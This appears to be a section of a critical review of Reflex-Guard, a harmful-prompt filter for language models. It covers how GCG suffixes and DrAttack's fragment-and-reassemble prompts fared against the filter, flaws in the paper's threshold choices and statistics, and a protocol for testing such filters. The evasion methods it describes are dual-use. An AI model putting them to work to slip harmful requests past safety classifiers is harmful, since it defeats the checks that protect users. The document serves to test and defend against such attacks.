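### Were Reflex-Guard's noise suffixes aimed at it?

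Ahmed and colleagues tested their filter, Reflex-Guard, on attack types absent from its training data. At its usual threshold of 0.25, it caught all 60 harmful prompts with GCG-style suffixes, giving them an average score of 0.79.

The Reflex-Guard paper doesn't state how the suffixes were made. GCG normally optimises a suffix against a chatbot, and the paper acknowledges that it didn't test attackers who know the embedding model or the classifier, so the suffixes were almost certainly not aimed at Reflex-Guard. The result shows that noise meant for a chatbot didn't hide a harmful request from this filter, but it is no evidence of resistance to universal triggers. Even for this kind of noise, 60 detections out of 60 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

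At the same threshold, Reflex-Guard caught none of 60 prompts made with DrAttack, a method that breaks up a harmful request and reassembles it inside a harmless-looking frame. Those prompts scored 0.05 on average. After seeing the scores, Ahmed and colleagues tried lower thresholds and found that 0.03 caught all 60, while 0.05 caught 58%. They also write that most scores were between 0.019 and 0.023, which can't be right if a threshold of 0.03 caught every prompt.

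They report no false alarms at a threshold of 0.03, but they base this on scores for harmless prompts that are incompatible with the precision they report at 0.25. They also suggest using the lower threshold only for prompts with telltale phrases, such as a claim to be doing research, but an attacker who knew the phrases could avoid them.

They also suggest sending prompts with scores near the threshold to a person or a slower language model. This saves time but doesn't protect against attacks that push the score far below the threshold, as DrAttack did. To catch such attacks, a second filter has to read everything the first one passes. SelfGrader takes 0.77 seconds per prompt, about 20 times as long as Reflex-Guard's fastest version, although the two teams used different hardware.

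### How a developer should test a filter

The developer should set the threshold before the test, using ordinary harmless texts and the highest false-alarm rate that users will tolerate, and keep it fixed throughout. Ahmed and colleagues chose a new threshold after seeing the attack, so their results measure how well the filter could have done if the developer had known about the attack in advance.

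The search for triggers and the final test need separate sets of harmful texts, and neither set should overlap with the filter's training data. Otherwise a string that works on only a few particular texts may look universal. The test set also has to be large enough to show that misses are rare. If the filter misses none of 300 independent texts, the developer can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. The set should include long texts and every language the product accepts, because a trigger's effect may vary with length and language.

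The test should include each harmful text unchanged, with the trigger, and with random ordinary words of the same total length in the trigger's place. If the filter misses 10% of the unchanged texts, 25% of those with random words and 60% of those with the trigger, dilution explains about 15 points of the increase and the particular string explains the other 35. The developer must not pick the control words for their effect. Arockiaraj and colleagues drew candidate words at random but kept the most damaging, which lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91% to 11%, close to the 9% from a full search.

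False alarms need to be measured again after any defence is added, both on normal traffic and on harmless texts that contain the trigger words. Retraining on triggers or blocking them could easily make a filter reject any text containing a particular ordinary word, and those rejections would look like successes in a test that used only harmful texts.

Finally, someone should attack the complete filter, including any correction to the embeddings and any second check. The search should target the score that decides the filter's verdict, and continue until more computation stops producing better triggers. The developer then runs the best string once, unchanged, on the held-out texts.
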